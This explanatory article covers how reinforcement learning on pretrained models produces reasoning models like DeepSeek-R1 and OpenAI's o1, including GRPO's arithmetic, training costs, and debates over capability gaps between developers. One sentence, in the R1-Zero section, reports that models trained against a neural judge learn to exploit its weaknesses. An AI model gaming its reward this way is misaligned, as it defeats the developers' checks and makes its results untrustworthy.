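# Reinforcement learning for reasoning models, and whether several AI developers will stay at similar capability

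## How reasoning models are made, and the question their spread raised

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Developers first train a network to predict text, then train it further on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released the first prominent reasoning model in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released one that anyone could download, with similar scores in mathematics and programming. People who follow the field have argued ever since about whether several developers will keep producing similarly capable models or the biggest spenders will build a growing lead.

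### Two stages of training

In pretraining, a developer takes trillions of tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The pretraining loss is the average, over all the tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right one, so a lower loss means better predictions. The resulting model, called a base model, can continue almost any kind of text, including worked solutions, but the developer has not yet trained it to get the answers right.

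The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and an algorithm changes the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers had used a little RL for years, mostly to make chatbots helpful and polite, with scores that approximated human preferences. Reasoning models rely on verifiable rewards, which are scores a program can assign by itself by checking whether the final number matches the known answer or the code passes its tests. RL plays no part in the pretraining loss, so that loss does not measure how well this second stage has gone.

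*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows how DeepSeek's half-trained model worked on a math problem. The task was to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where *a* is greater than 1. Squaring twice gives x⁴ − 2ax² − x + a² − a = 0. Its four solutions are all real and add up to zero, so a solver who stopped there would answer 0. But squaring can introduce false solutions, and only one of the four satisfies the original equation, so the right answer is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. The model got as far as the fourth-degree equation, then wrote "wait" and went back to recheck its steps from the beginning.

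Written working like this is called a chain of thought. In that training run, the checking program checked that the chain of thought was between the right markers, but did not check its content. It gave a reward of 1 if the final expression matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

DeepSeek's algorithm draws 16 answers to each question and scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 are right, and right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, ignoring the reward for formatting, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the model more likely to produce the text of the four right answers, including their working, and less likely to produce the text of the other twelve.

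### Compute, and why developers watch it

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3, the base for DeepSeek's reasoning model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists 3.4 × 10²⁴.

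The other common unit is the GPU-hour, one AI chip running for one hour. It is easier to convert to money but harder to compare across chips of different speeds. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or $5.3 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That figure excludes the cost of earlier research and trial runs.

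RL compute is the training compute used in the reinforcement learning stage, and in DeepSeek's case it was small compared with pretraining. Guo and colleagues put the whole step from base model to finished reasoning model at 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000, a little over 5% of what pretraining had taken. Epoch's FLOP estimates imply a larger share, nearly a fifth.

A model also uses compute each time it answers. This is inference compute, and it grows with the length of the chain of thought.

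Developers watch compute because capability has risen with it in a fairly regular way. Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), gives an illustrative case: a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and was among the first to document such scaling laws. Algorithmic progress lowers the cost of reaching any given capability, so that a developer might reach the same 40% for $5 million. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that it cut this cost about fourfold a year.

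OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of its first reasoning models, showed the same pattern for the new stage. Its charts show accuracy on a mathematics contest rising smoothly with RL compute and with inference compute. Both charts plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so each further step in accuracy takes roughly a multiple of the compute already used.

The richest developers did not appear to be well ahead in the winter of 2024–25, although this account implies that they should have been. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two of its Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

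### From o1-preview to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Its earlier model GPT-4o had solved 12% of the problems on the AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students. The preview solved 45%, and the full o1, released in December, solved 74%. OpenAI said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, but disclosed little else. It hid the raw chains of thought from users and listed competitive advantage among its reasons.

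DeepSeek (2024) announced DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December. DeepSeek (2025) followed it on 20 January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the V3 base, and described its performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1". R1 was open-weight, meaning anyone could download its parameters and run it. DeepSeek also released six smaller models made by distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

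The phrase "on par" was accurate for some subjects but overstated R1's results in others. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME against 79.2% for o1, and its competitive programming rating was 2029 against 2061. It was behind on graduate-level science questions, 71.5% to 75.7%, and far behind on short factual questions, 30.1% to 47.0%. The results were closest where a program can check answers and furthest apart on the recall of facts, which a model mostly learns in pretraining. Guo and colleagues took the o1 figures from OpenAI's reports because they had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. Other developers were also close. Anthropic released a reasoning model in February 2025, and Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March.

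This closeness could be a passing effect of a new and cheap method, or it could be the normal state of the field. Within days of R1's release, Amodei wrote that several companies could "temporarily" make good reasoning models because everyone was spending so little on the RL stage, and that this would soon end as spending rose. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle that has already happened three times, in which one developer finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up.

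These accounts imply opposite changes in the gap between developers over the life of a method. If Amodei is right, the gap is smallest when the method is new and widens as the method gets more expensive. In the cycle SemiAnalysis describes, the leader's advantage is largest at the start and then shrinks. The evidence from January 2025 can't settle which account is right, because R1 was close to o1 but also behind it. Later evidence can at least partly settle the question.

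### Three different gaps

That record is easy to misread because "the gap" can refer to any of three comparisons. The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given date, and a follower is a developer whose best model is behind it. People often have different followers in mind.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the ten best models of late 2025, from leading US developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were probably within a few months of each other in capability. Epoch AI found that Chinese developers trailed US ones by an average of seven months from 2023 on. It also found an average gap of four months, from January 2026, between open-weight models and closed ones, which customers can reach only through the developer's own service.

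Chinese models and open-weight models overlap heavily but are not the same group, though much commentary has treated them as one since R1, which was both. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is a closed Chinese model, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight American one. The averages of seven months and four months don't show that open-weight developers are ahead of Chinese ones, because the averages cover different years and most of the strongest open-weight models come from China.

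A forecast can also be right about some developers and wrong about others. Rising costs might exclude every developer without a vast supply of chips and still leave a handful of American companies at similar capability. Amodei's essay is consistent with this outcome, because he expected "multiple companies" in the United States to have the millions of chips they would need and doubted only whether China would.

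### What "months behind" means

To say that one model is behind another, somebody has to put both on a common scale. Single benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) serve badly, because good models soon get nearly everything right and the test stops separating them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one number. The method, which Ho and colleagues set out, gives each model *m* a capability C and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D and a slope α, and supposes that

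score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed relative to each other, so long as other models link their tests.

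Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary zero point and unit size by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, measured by the time a human needs. The best models' scores have risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models.

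A lag converts such scores into time. It is the number of months between when the frontier reached some level of capability and when a given developer or group did. On a chart with one rising line for the leaders and another for the followers, the lag is the horizontal distance between them.

In practice, scores rise in steps as models are released, and R1's lag behind OpenAI can reasonably be measured in several ways that give different answers. R1 came out on 20 January 2025 with an ECI of about 139. OpenAI's o1-mini, released on 12 September 2024, has an ECI of about 137, and the full o1, released on 17 December, about 143. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), an online tracker that uses a different index, counts from the first closed model that scored at least as high as the follower. By that rule, R1 was five weeks behind o1. Counting instead from o1-mini, the best model R1 had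 overtaken, gives a lag of just over four months. Cloutier and colleagues, using their own choice of benchmarks, judge that R1 had not yet caught up with o1, and that DeepSeek did so only with an updated version in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for R1 runs from about 137 to 141, which at 14 points a year equals nearly four months of progress at the frontier. A difference of a month or two between single models therefore means very little, and averages over many models are more reliable.

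A follower may match a capability level soon after the leader reached it and still need much longer to reach the leader's current level, so even a well-measured lag doesn't show how long catching up will take. Epoch found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months, which corresponded to a gap of 8 ECI points. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to get from one to the other.

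Some errors lean in a known direction. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune models to well-known benchmarks, and sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do it more, which would make their models look closer to the leaders than they are. The measured lag also depends on the skill tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the open-weight lag on a cybersecurity version of the index at six to seven months in October 2026. Nearly all public comparisons count only released models and go by release dates. Cloutier and colleagues count 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. If leaders hold their models back for longer than followers do, the public lag is shorter than the real one.

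## Why reinforcement learning on a pretrained model produces reasoning

DeepSeek came close to o1 in mathematics with a reward that depended almost entirely on final answers. The training did not reward planning or checking, but the model learned to do both. This happened because the base model already reached right answers occasionally, and the algorithm reinforced whatever tended to come before them. Researchers still disagree about how much the base model and the algorithm each contribute, and the answer matters for competition between developers. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities gained in pretraining, a developer with a good base model needs little more to produce a good reasoning model. If it adds new abilities, the developer that does the most reinforcement learning may move well ahead of the others.

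### How the update works

DeepSeek's algorithm is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). "Policy" is the usual reinforcement learning term for the model being trained. GRPO scores each answer against the average of its group. In the earlier example, four of 16 answers were right, and each right answer got +1.73 while each wrong one got −0.58. This score is the answer's advantage, written A_i for answer *i*.

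More generally, if a share *m* of the answers in a group is right, each right answer gets √((1 − m)/m) and each wrong one gets −√(m/(1 − m)). If only one of 16 answers is right, it gets +3.87 and the 15 wrong ones get −0.26 each. If 15 are right, the one wrong answer gets −3.87. Training therefore pushes hardest on answers that are rare in their group, such as a lucky success on a hard question or a slip on an easy one.

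The next step turns advantages into changes of the parameters. For each answer, let ρ_i be the probability that the updated model gives to that text, divided by the probability that the model gave it when it wrote it. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the group's average of

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_i.

Every ρ starts at 1. The average goes up when right answers become more likely and wrong ones less likely. The clip function keeps ρ within a range, which limits how far one update can shift the model toward any one answer. In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set ε to 10, so a right answer stops raising the average once it has become 11 times as likely. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a lower ε can cancel the update for many tokens, and a higher one can make training unstable. The last term, D_i, measures how far the model has moved from a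 reference copy of itself, and β, set at 0.001, is the weight of the penalty for moving. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's movement without tying it to its starting point.

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. This network has to predict from a half-written answer whether the end will be right, which is hard because a reasoning model may correct itself later. GRPO doesn't use a second network and instead compares each answer's score with the group's average.

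Nothing in these formulas refers to reasoning. The reward is for the whole answer, so every token in a right answer gets the same advantage, including the useless ones. Training reinforces useful habits more than useless ones only across many answers. Suppose that in the group with four right answers, six answers included a recheck of the algebra, and three of those six were right. Of the ten without a recheck, one was right. The advantages of the answers with a recheck add up to 3 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about +3.5, and those of the others to about −3.5. The update makes rechecking more likely, although the program that checks the answers does not test for it. If a stock phrase is equally common in right and wrong answers, the updates to its probability cancel out on average.

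### What the base model has to supply

If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The same is true if all 16 are right. Leaving aside the small reward for formatting, a group teaches the model something only if it holds both right and wrong answers. For a question that the model answers correctly with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of such a mixed group is

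1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶.

DeepSeek used 32 questions in each training step, which gives the last column here.

| Success rate on one attempt | Chance of a mixed group | Mixed groups per step of 32 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 31 |
| 1% | 15% | 5 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.05, or one every 20 steps |

At a success rate of 20%, almost every group of answers is useful for training. At 0.01%, the model would write about 10,000 answers for each useful group, wasting nearly all the computation. A network without pretraining would do far worse, since it outputs random tokens and would practically never solve a contest problem. Pretraining has to come first because it raises the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to work.

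The formula is symmetrical, so a question the model gets right 99% of the time is as uninformative as one it gets right 1% of the time. Training questions stop being useful as the model improves, so the developer has to find harder ones.

DeepSeek's base model solved 15.6% of AIME problems on a single attempt. If it had exactly that chance on every problem, 93% of groups would contain both correct and incorrect answers. The real share must have been lower, because the model solved some problems often and others almost never, but it was clearly enough for training to work.

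Reinforcement learning produces reasoning partly because of what the model saw in pretraining. Guo and colleagues report that the pretraining text for DeepSeek's base model contained a great deal of mathematics and code, along with web pages that included a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not include those answers on purpose. The base model had therefore already seen plenty of worked reasoning and could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

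OpenAI's experience supports the same conclusion. In OpenAI's November 2026 article *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki recalls that GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, but that GPT-4, which had a lower pretraining loss, could use a chain of thought productively. That ability in GPT-4 led OpenAI to train for it directly.

### R1-Zero, trained without worked examples

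The cleanest public test of the method is R1-Zero, a model DeepSeek trained while developing R1. After pretraining, developers normally start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. DeepSeek skipped this step and applied GRPO directly to the base model. Guo and colleagues suspected that human solutions would limit the model, because people tend to leave false starts and checking out of the solutions they write up.

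DeepSeek's set-up was simple. It used a short template to instruct the model to reason before answering, and a checking program that gave equal weight to a correct answer and the right format. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to judge reasoning tasks because it had found that, during long training, a model learns to exploit such a judge's weaknesses, which is known as reward hacking.

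The model generated 512 answers in each of the run's 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in total. Its accuracy on the AIME, with a single attempt at each problem, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, accuracy reached 86.7%. Both results are well above the average score of the students who take the contest.

The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length. Longer attempts succeeded more often, so training favored them. For most of the run, DeepSeek capped answers at 32,768 tokens. When it doubled the cap at step 8,200, accuracy and length both jumped, which suggests that the old cap had been cutting off solutions that would have been correct. The model also rechecked its work more often, and at one point in the run its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased.

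R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, its working was hard to read, and it was weak at tasks such as writing. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples, and then applied reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned the model again on about 800,000 examples, a figure from the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). It then ran a second round of reinforcement learning, partly with rewards that approximated human preferences.

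This extra work did little for mathematics. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, two points more than R1-Zero, and its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 75.8% to 71.5%. It improved much more at following instructions, where its score rose from 46.6% to 83.3%, and at competitive programming, where its rating rose from 1444 to 2029. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model had already produced nearly all of R1's ability to solve problems with a short answer that a program can check.

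### New ability, or old ability made reliable

A rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or that it could already solve most of them and training only taught it to do so on the first try.

The developers lean towards the second account. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions and a reliable checker unlock it. Pachocki describes prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to "elicit the latent capabilities" of a pretrained model. One of R1's intermediate stages supports this view. After fine-tuning on those few thousand examples, and before any reinforcement learning, the model scored 59.0% on the AIME. So few examples can hardly have taught it much new mathematics; they mostly showed it how to work through a problem at length.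 Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the question directly in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

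A hypothetical example shows how allowing more attempts can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a base model attempts 100 problems, solving 50 of them half the time and the rest 1% of the time. It averages 25.5% on one attempt and solves about 96 problems over 256 attempts. If, after reinforcement learning, it solves 70 problems 90% of the time and never solves the other 30, it averages 63% on one attempt but solves only 70 problems over 256 attempts. Training has made the model much more reliable but has narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

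Yue and colleagues found this crossing of the curves in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when *k* was small, but the base models overtook them as *k* grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. By contrast, a model trained by distillation, which means learning from a stronger model's outputs, could solve problems that its base model could not.

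One objection is that a model given many attempts can succeed by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that picked numbers at random would hit the right one within 256 tries about 23% of the time. To address this, Yue and colleagues read the base models' working on some of the hardest problems and found valid solutions. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a random guess has almost no chance of passing the tests.

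A more serious objection is that the training runs were short. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), at the chip company Nvidia, argued in *ProRL* that earlier studies had stopped after a few hundred steps and had relied too much on mathematics, which base models have already seen a lot of. They trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mix of mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains in range were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On several mathematics benchmarks, where it had been strong, pass@k at large *k* did not improve or even fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. DeepSeek had also already distilled R1's reasoning into the starting model, so the result shows that long training can extend a model's range, but is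 weaker evidence of what it would do for a model fresh from pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that kind of doubt in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained their own models on artificial reasoning problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult for the model but not out of reach. We would expect this from the arithmetic of mixed groups, since a model learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves.

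The two accounts are also closer than they look. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete a 20-step solution about once in a million attempts, so a group of 16 attempts will almost never include a success. But the same model solves a three-step problem one time in eight, and 88% of groups on such a problem contain both successes and failures. If training on short problems raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model completes the 20-step solution 36% of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve problems that were out of reach in practice because it is more reliable at the steps it already knew.

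So "eliciting" ability can achieve a great deal, and the published experiments support a position between eliciting existing ability and creating new ability. Short runs on familiar mathematics mostly make a model more reliable. Longer runs on well-chosen problems can extend the range of problems it solves, but they build on what the base model can sometimes do. The difference between reliability and range matters little to most users, since a person who asks one question wants one right answer and can't pick it out from 256 attempts. It matters more in programming and formal proof, where a program can check the attempts and find the one that works.

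### The same pretraining loss, very different scores

These experiments used small or medium-sized models. Late in 2026, two leading companies published figures on their own models that bear on the same question. Pachocki's article gave the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered with Anthropic's. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and the two were discussing whether developers should agree to pause at certain levels of loss. Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on the article, gives these figures:

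| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI measured the losses on some of its own code that it had kept out of training. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means that it typically gave the correct next token a probability of 40.5%. For GPT-4.5, the probability was 41.6%. This small increase came with ten more points on the index.

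GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's attempt to get a better model mainly through more pretraining. Compared with GPT-4o, it gained ten points, while the reasoning models gained 15.5 and then 22 points with practically no change in loss. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports that Kaplan thinks a model's loss tends to set a minimum for its capability but not a maximum. Pachocki agrees, and says one weakness of loss as a measure is that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly raises capability without lowering loss.

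The index scores look sound, since Epoch AI's public version of the index gives almost the same results, 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at the settings open to the public. This affects comparisons between the two companies, but not among OpenAI's models.

It is less clear what caused the gains. The table shows only that everything OpenAI did after pretraining added 15.5 points in total. The equal losses of GPT-4o and o1 are not in themselves a finding about reinforcement learning, because two products built on the same base model have the same loss regardless of later training.

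Reinforcement learning was only one of the differences between OpenAI's reasoning models and its earlier models. OpenAI has not said which models it built from which others. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, an outside reconstruction, supposes that the company combined reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems with fine-tuning on high-quality data. The reasoning models also write far more before they answer, so some of their advantage comes from using more compute at inference.

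Anthropic's models show that changes other than the reasoning step can also raise scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's scale, which is not comparable with OpenAI's. According to 机器之心, they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a reasoning model, so the October update gained its 2.9 points without the reasoning step. The much larger gain of 7.6 points came with that step.

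The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss in OpenAI's figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. He cautions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which alone could shift the loss because it is an average per token. That change came before o1 and o3, so it does not affect the comparison of those two models with GPT-4o.

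Pretraining has since started to matter more again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. According to 机器之心's account of their analysis, the capability index has not sped up nearly as much. So a given fall in loss does not raise the index by a fixed number of points, just as a given loss does not determine a model's score.

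Pachocki still thinks that the loss tracks the deeper source of new abilities. OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Mowshowitz does not doubt this account but points out that everything else was improving at the same time. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to crediting reinforcement learning alone for the jump from GPT-4o to o1.

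### What reasoning training was worth in compute

Index points are hard to compare with money or chips. In 2025 Epoch AI expressed the improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain", the amount of extra pretraining compute that would have had the same effect.

Epoch took a family of models without reasoning training, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve to their benchmark scores plotted against training compute. It used the curve to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would need to match a reasoning model's score. It then divided that estimate by the training compute of the reasoning model's counterpart without reasoning training to get the gain. For o1 and its counterpart GPT-4o, the gain was about ninefold on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

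For Anthropic's models, Epoch compared the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from no gain to a hundredfold gain, with a central value of about tenfold. Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, Epoch could separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. The two contributed about equally. Since the factors multiply, a tenfold gain would mean roughly threefold from each.

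Epoch thinks the reasoning models in its comparison most likely took less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts, but they took more compute to run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking, and extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20.

The tenfold gain is a rough estimate. Epoch had few models to fit its curves to, and some of them may have been trained on the test questions. Epoch also had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. For example, o3 may have come from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. The curves also leave out improvements in pretraining methods over the same period, which could make the estimate too low. Even so, a gain anywhere near tenfold was exceptional for a method that added only a fifth to training compute.

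The tenfold figure comes from three mathematics and science benchmarks, which Epoch chose because they had the most data. Across Epoch's whole collection, reasoning produced practically no gain on about a tenth of the benchmarks and raised scores by more than five percentage points on most of the others. The benchmarks with little or no gain included a test of creative writing and a test of identifying where a photograph was taken. The creative writing result fits the mechanism, because fiction is hard to grade automatically and GRPO can only reinforce what the checker can recognize. But on a test of open-ended, creative answers, the reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4.5, which has a reputation for good writing and probably had much more pretraining.

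Benchmarks probably also overstate how well the method works. Their builders prefer questions with short, definite answers, which reinforcement learning handles best. Real work often takes longer to check, even when a check exists. In software engineering, for example, Guo and colleagues found that DeepSeek's R1 was not much better than DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had not used reinforcement learning extensively on such tasks because the tests that could have supplied the reward took too long to run.

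## Why the method spread across developers so quickly

Nine months after o1-preview, at least eight other developers had released reasoning models. The table lists an early model from each and the month the developer announced it.

| Developer | Model | Announced | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview | September 2024 | No |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | November 2024 | Yes |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 2024 | No |
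| DeepSeek | R1 | January 2025 | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi k1.5 | January 2025 | No |
| xAI | Grok 3 | February 2025 | No |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | No |
| Mistral AI | Magistral | June 2025 | Smaller version only |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | Yes |

These dates suggest that not every developer copied DeepSeek. Alibaba and Google announced their models before R1 came out, and Moonshot, another Chinese company, announced Kimi k1.5 on the same day. xAI and Anthropic followed within about five weeks, which is very little time to read a paper, train a large model and turn it into a product.

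All of these developers had seen OpenAI's announcement, though. It revealed little about the method but showed that the approach worked. According to Epoch AI, earlier attempts to improve reasoning, such as having a model search through a tree of possible solutions, had brought only modest gains. Before the announcement in September 2024, a team could easily have pursued the wrong approach.

DeepSeek's paper probably mattered more to the developers who came later. Mistral and MiniMax both trained with modified versions of GRPO, DeepSeek's algorithm.

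### What a developer needed

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the September 2025 Nature version of the R1 paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues name three requirements for the method: hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute. They could take a good base model for granted because DeepSeek already had one.

The base model was the expensive part of building a reasoning model. Ege Erdil argued in an analysis for Epoch AI that most of the difficulty was in having a base model as good, cheap and fast as DeepSeek-V3. Amodei called V3 the real innovation and thought R1 was much less interesting as engineering. The other developers in the table had also trained large base models for ordinary chatbots, so they had paid for most of a reasoning model before they knew that the final step, reinforcement learning, would work.

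Questions with checkable answers were plentiful. DeepSeek used 26,000 math problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug fixes from real software projects, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. Teachers and contest organizers had been writing questions and answers like these for decades.

Checking the answers was also easy. In mathematics, DeepSeek left out proofs, whose correctness is hard to determine, so it only had to compare final answers. Programming problems took more work because the contest sites don't publish their full tests. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the company made its own tests for 7,655 such problems. It had an older model write programs that generate test inputs, used known correct solutions to remove invalid tests, and kept the tests that exposed errors in known wrong solutions.

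The method was also public. DeepSeek had introduced GRPO in an earlier paper, and it released R1 under a license that lets other companies use and modify the model freely. By September 2025, people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. R1 showed its full chain of thought, so other developers could fine-tune their own models on that text.

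Developers who followed a published recipe still had problems to solve. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that GRPO at first failed to produce long reasoning in MiniMax's model. Words that often begin a change of course, such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait", were rare in the base model's output. One update could raise their probability by a large factor, and GRPO's clip function then excluded those tokens from the remaining updates on the same batch of answers. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates per batch, so most of the updates excluded the words that most needed reinforcement. The company wrote a new algorithm, CISPO, which limits each token's weight without dropping any tokens. In a test on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, CISPO matched the performance of DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, in half as many training steps.

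MiniMax also found that its training software and its text-generating software calculated slightly different probabilities for the same token, which kept the reward from rising. It solved this by computing the model's last layer at higher precision. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) tests the same fix on another model and estimates that it raised the success rate the model would eventually reach from 52% to 61%. The paper's final recipe combines techniques that other groups had already published, including CISPO. Within a year of R1, a newcomer could therefore read about many of the problems that earlier developers had to discover themselves.

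### What the training cost

DeepSeek did not disclose the cost of R1's reinforcement learning in January 2025. It gave the figures in September, in the material accompanying the Nature paper, and calculated them using an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Step | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
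| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero's training ran on 512 chips for about 198 hours. Khatri and colleagues round this to 100,000 GPU-hours, which is 3.75% of what pretraining took. It was still about 20 times the 5,000 GPU-hours that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives for V3's earlier fine-tuning and reinforcement learning combined.

Erdil had estimated a total of about $1 million soon after R1's release. The January version of the paper did not say how many questions DeepSeek used in each step or how many answers it drew to each, so Erdil took both numbers from the company's earlier work: 1,024 questions, with 64 answers to each. He also assumed 8,000 steps, 4,000 tokens per answer, and 8 FLOP per token for each of the 37 billion parameters in use. Multiplying these gives

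8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

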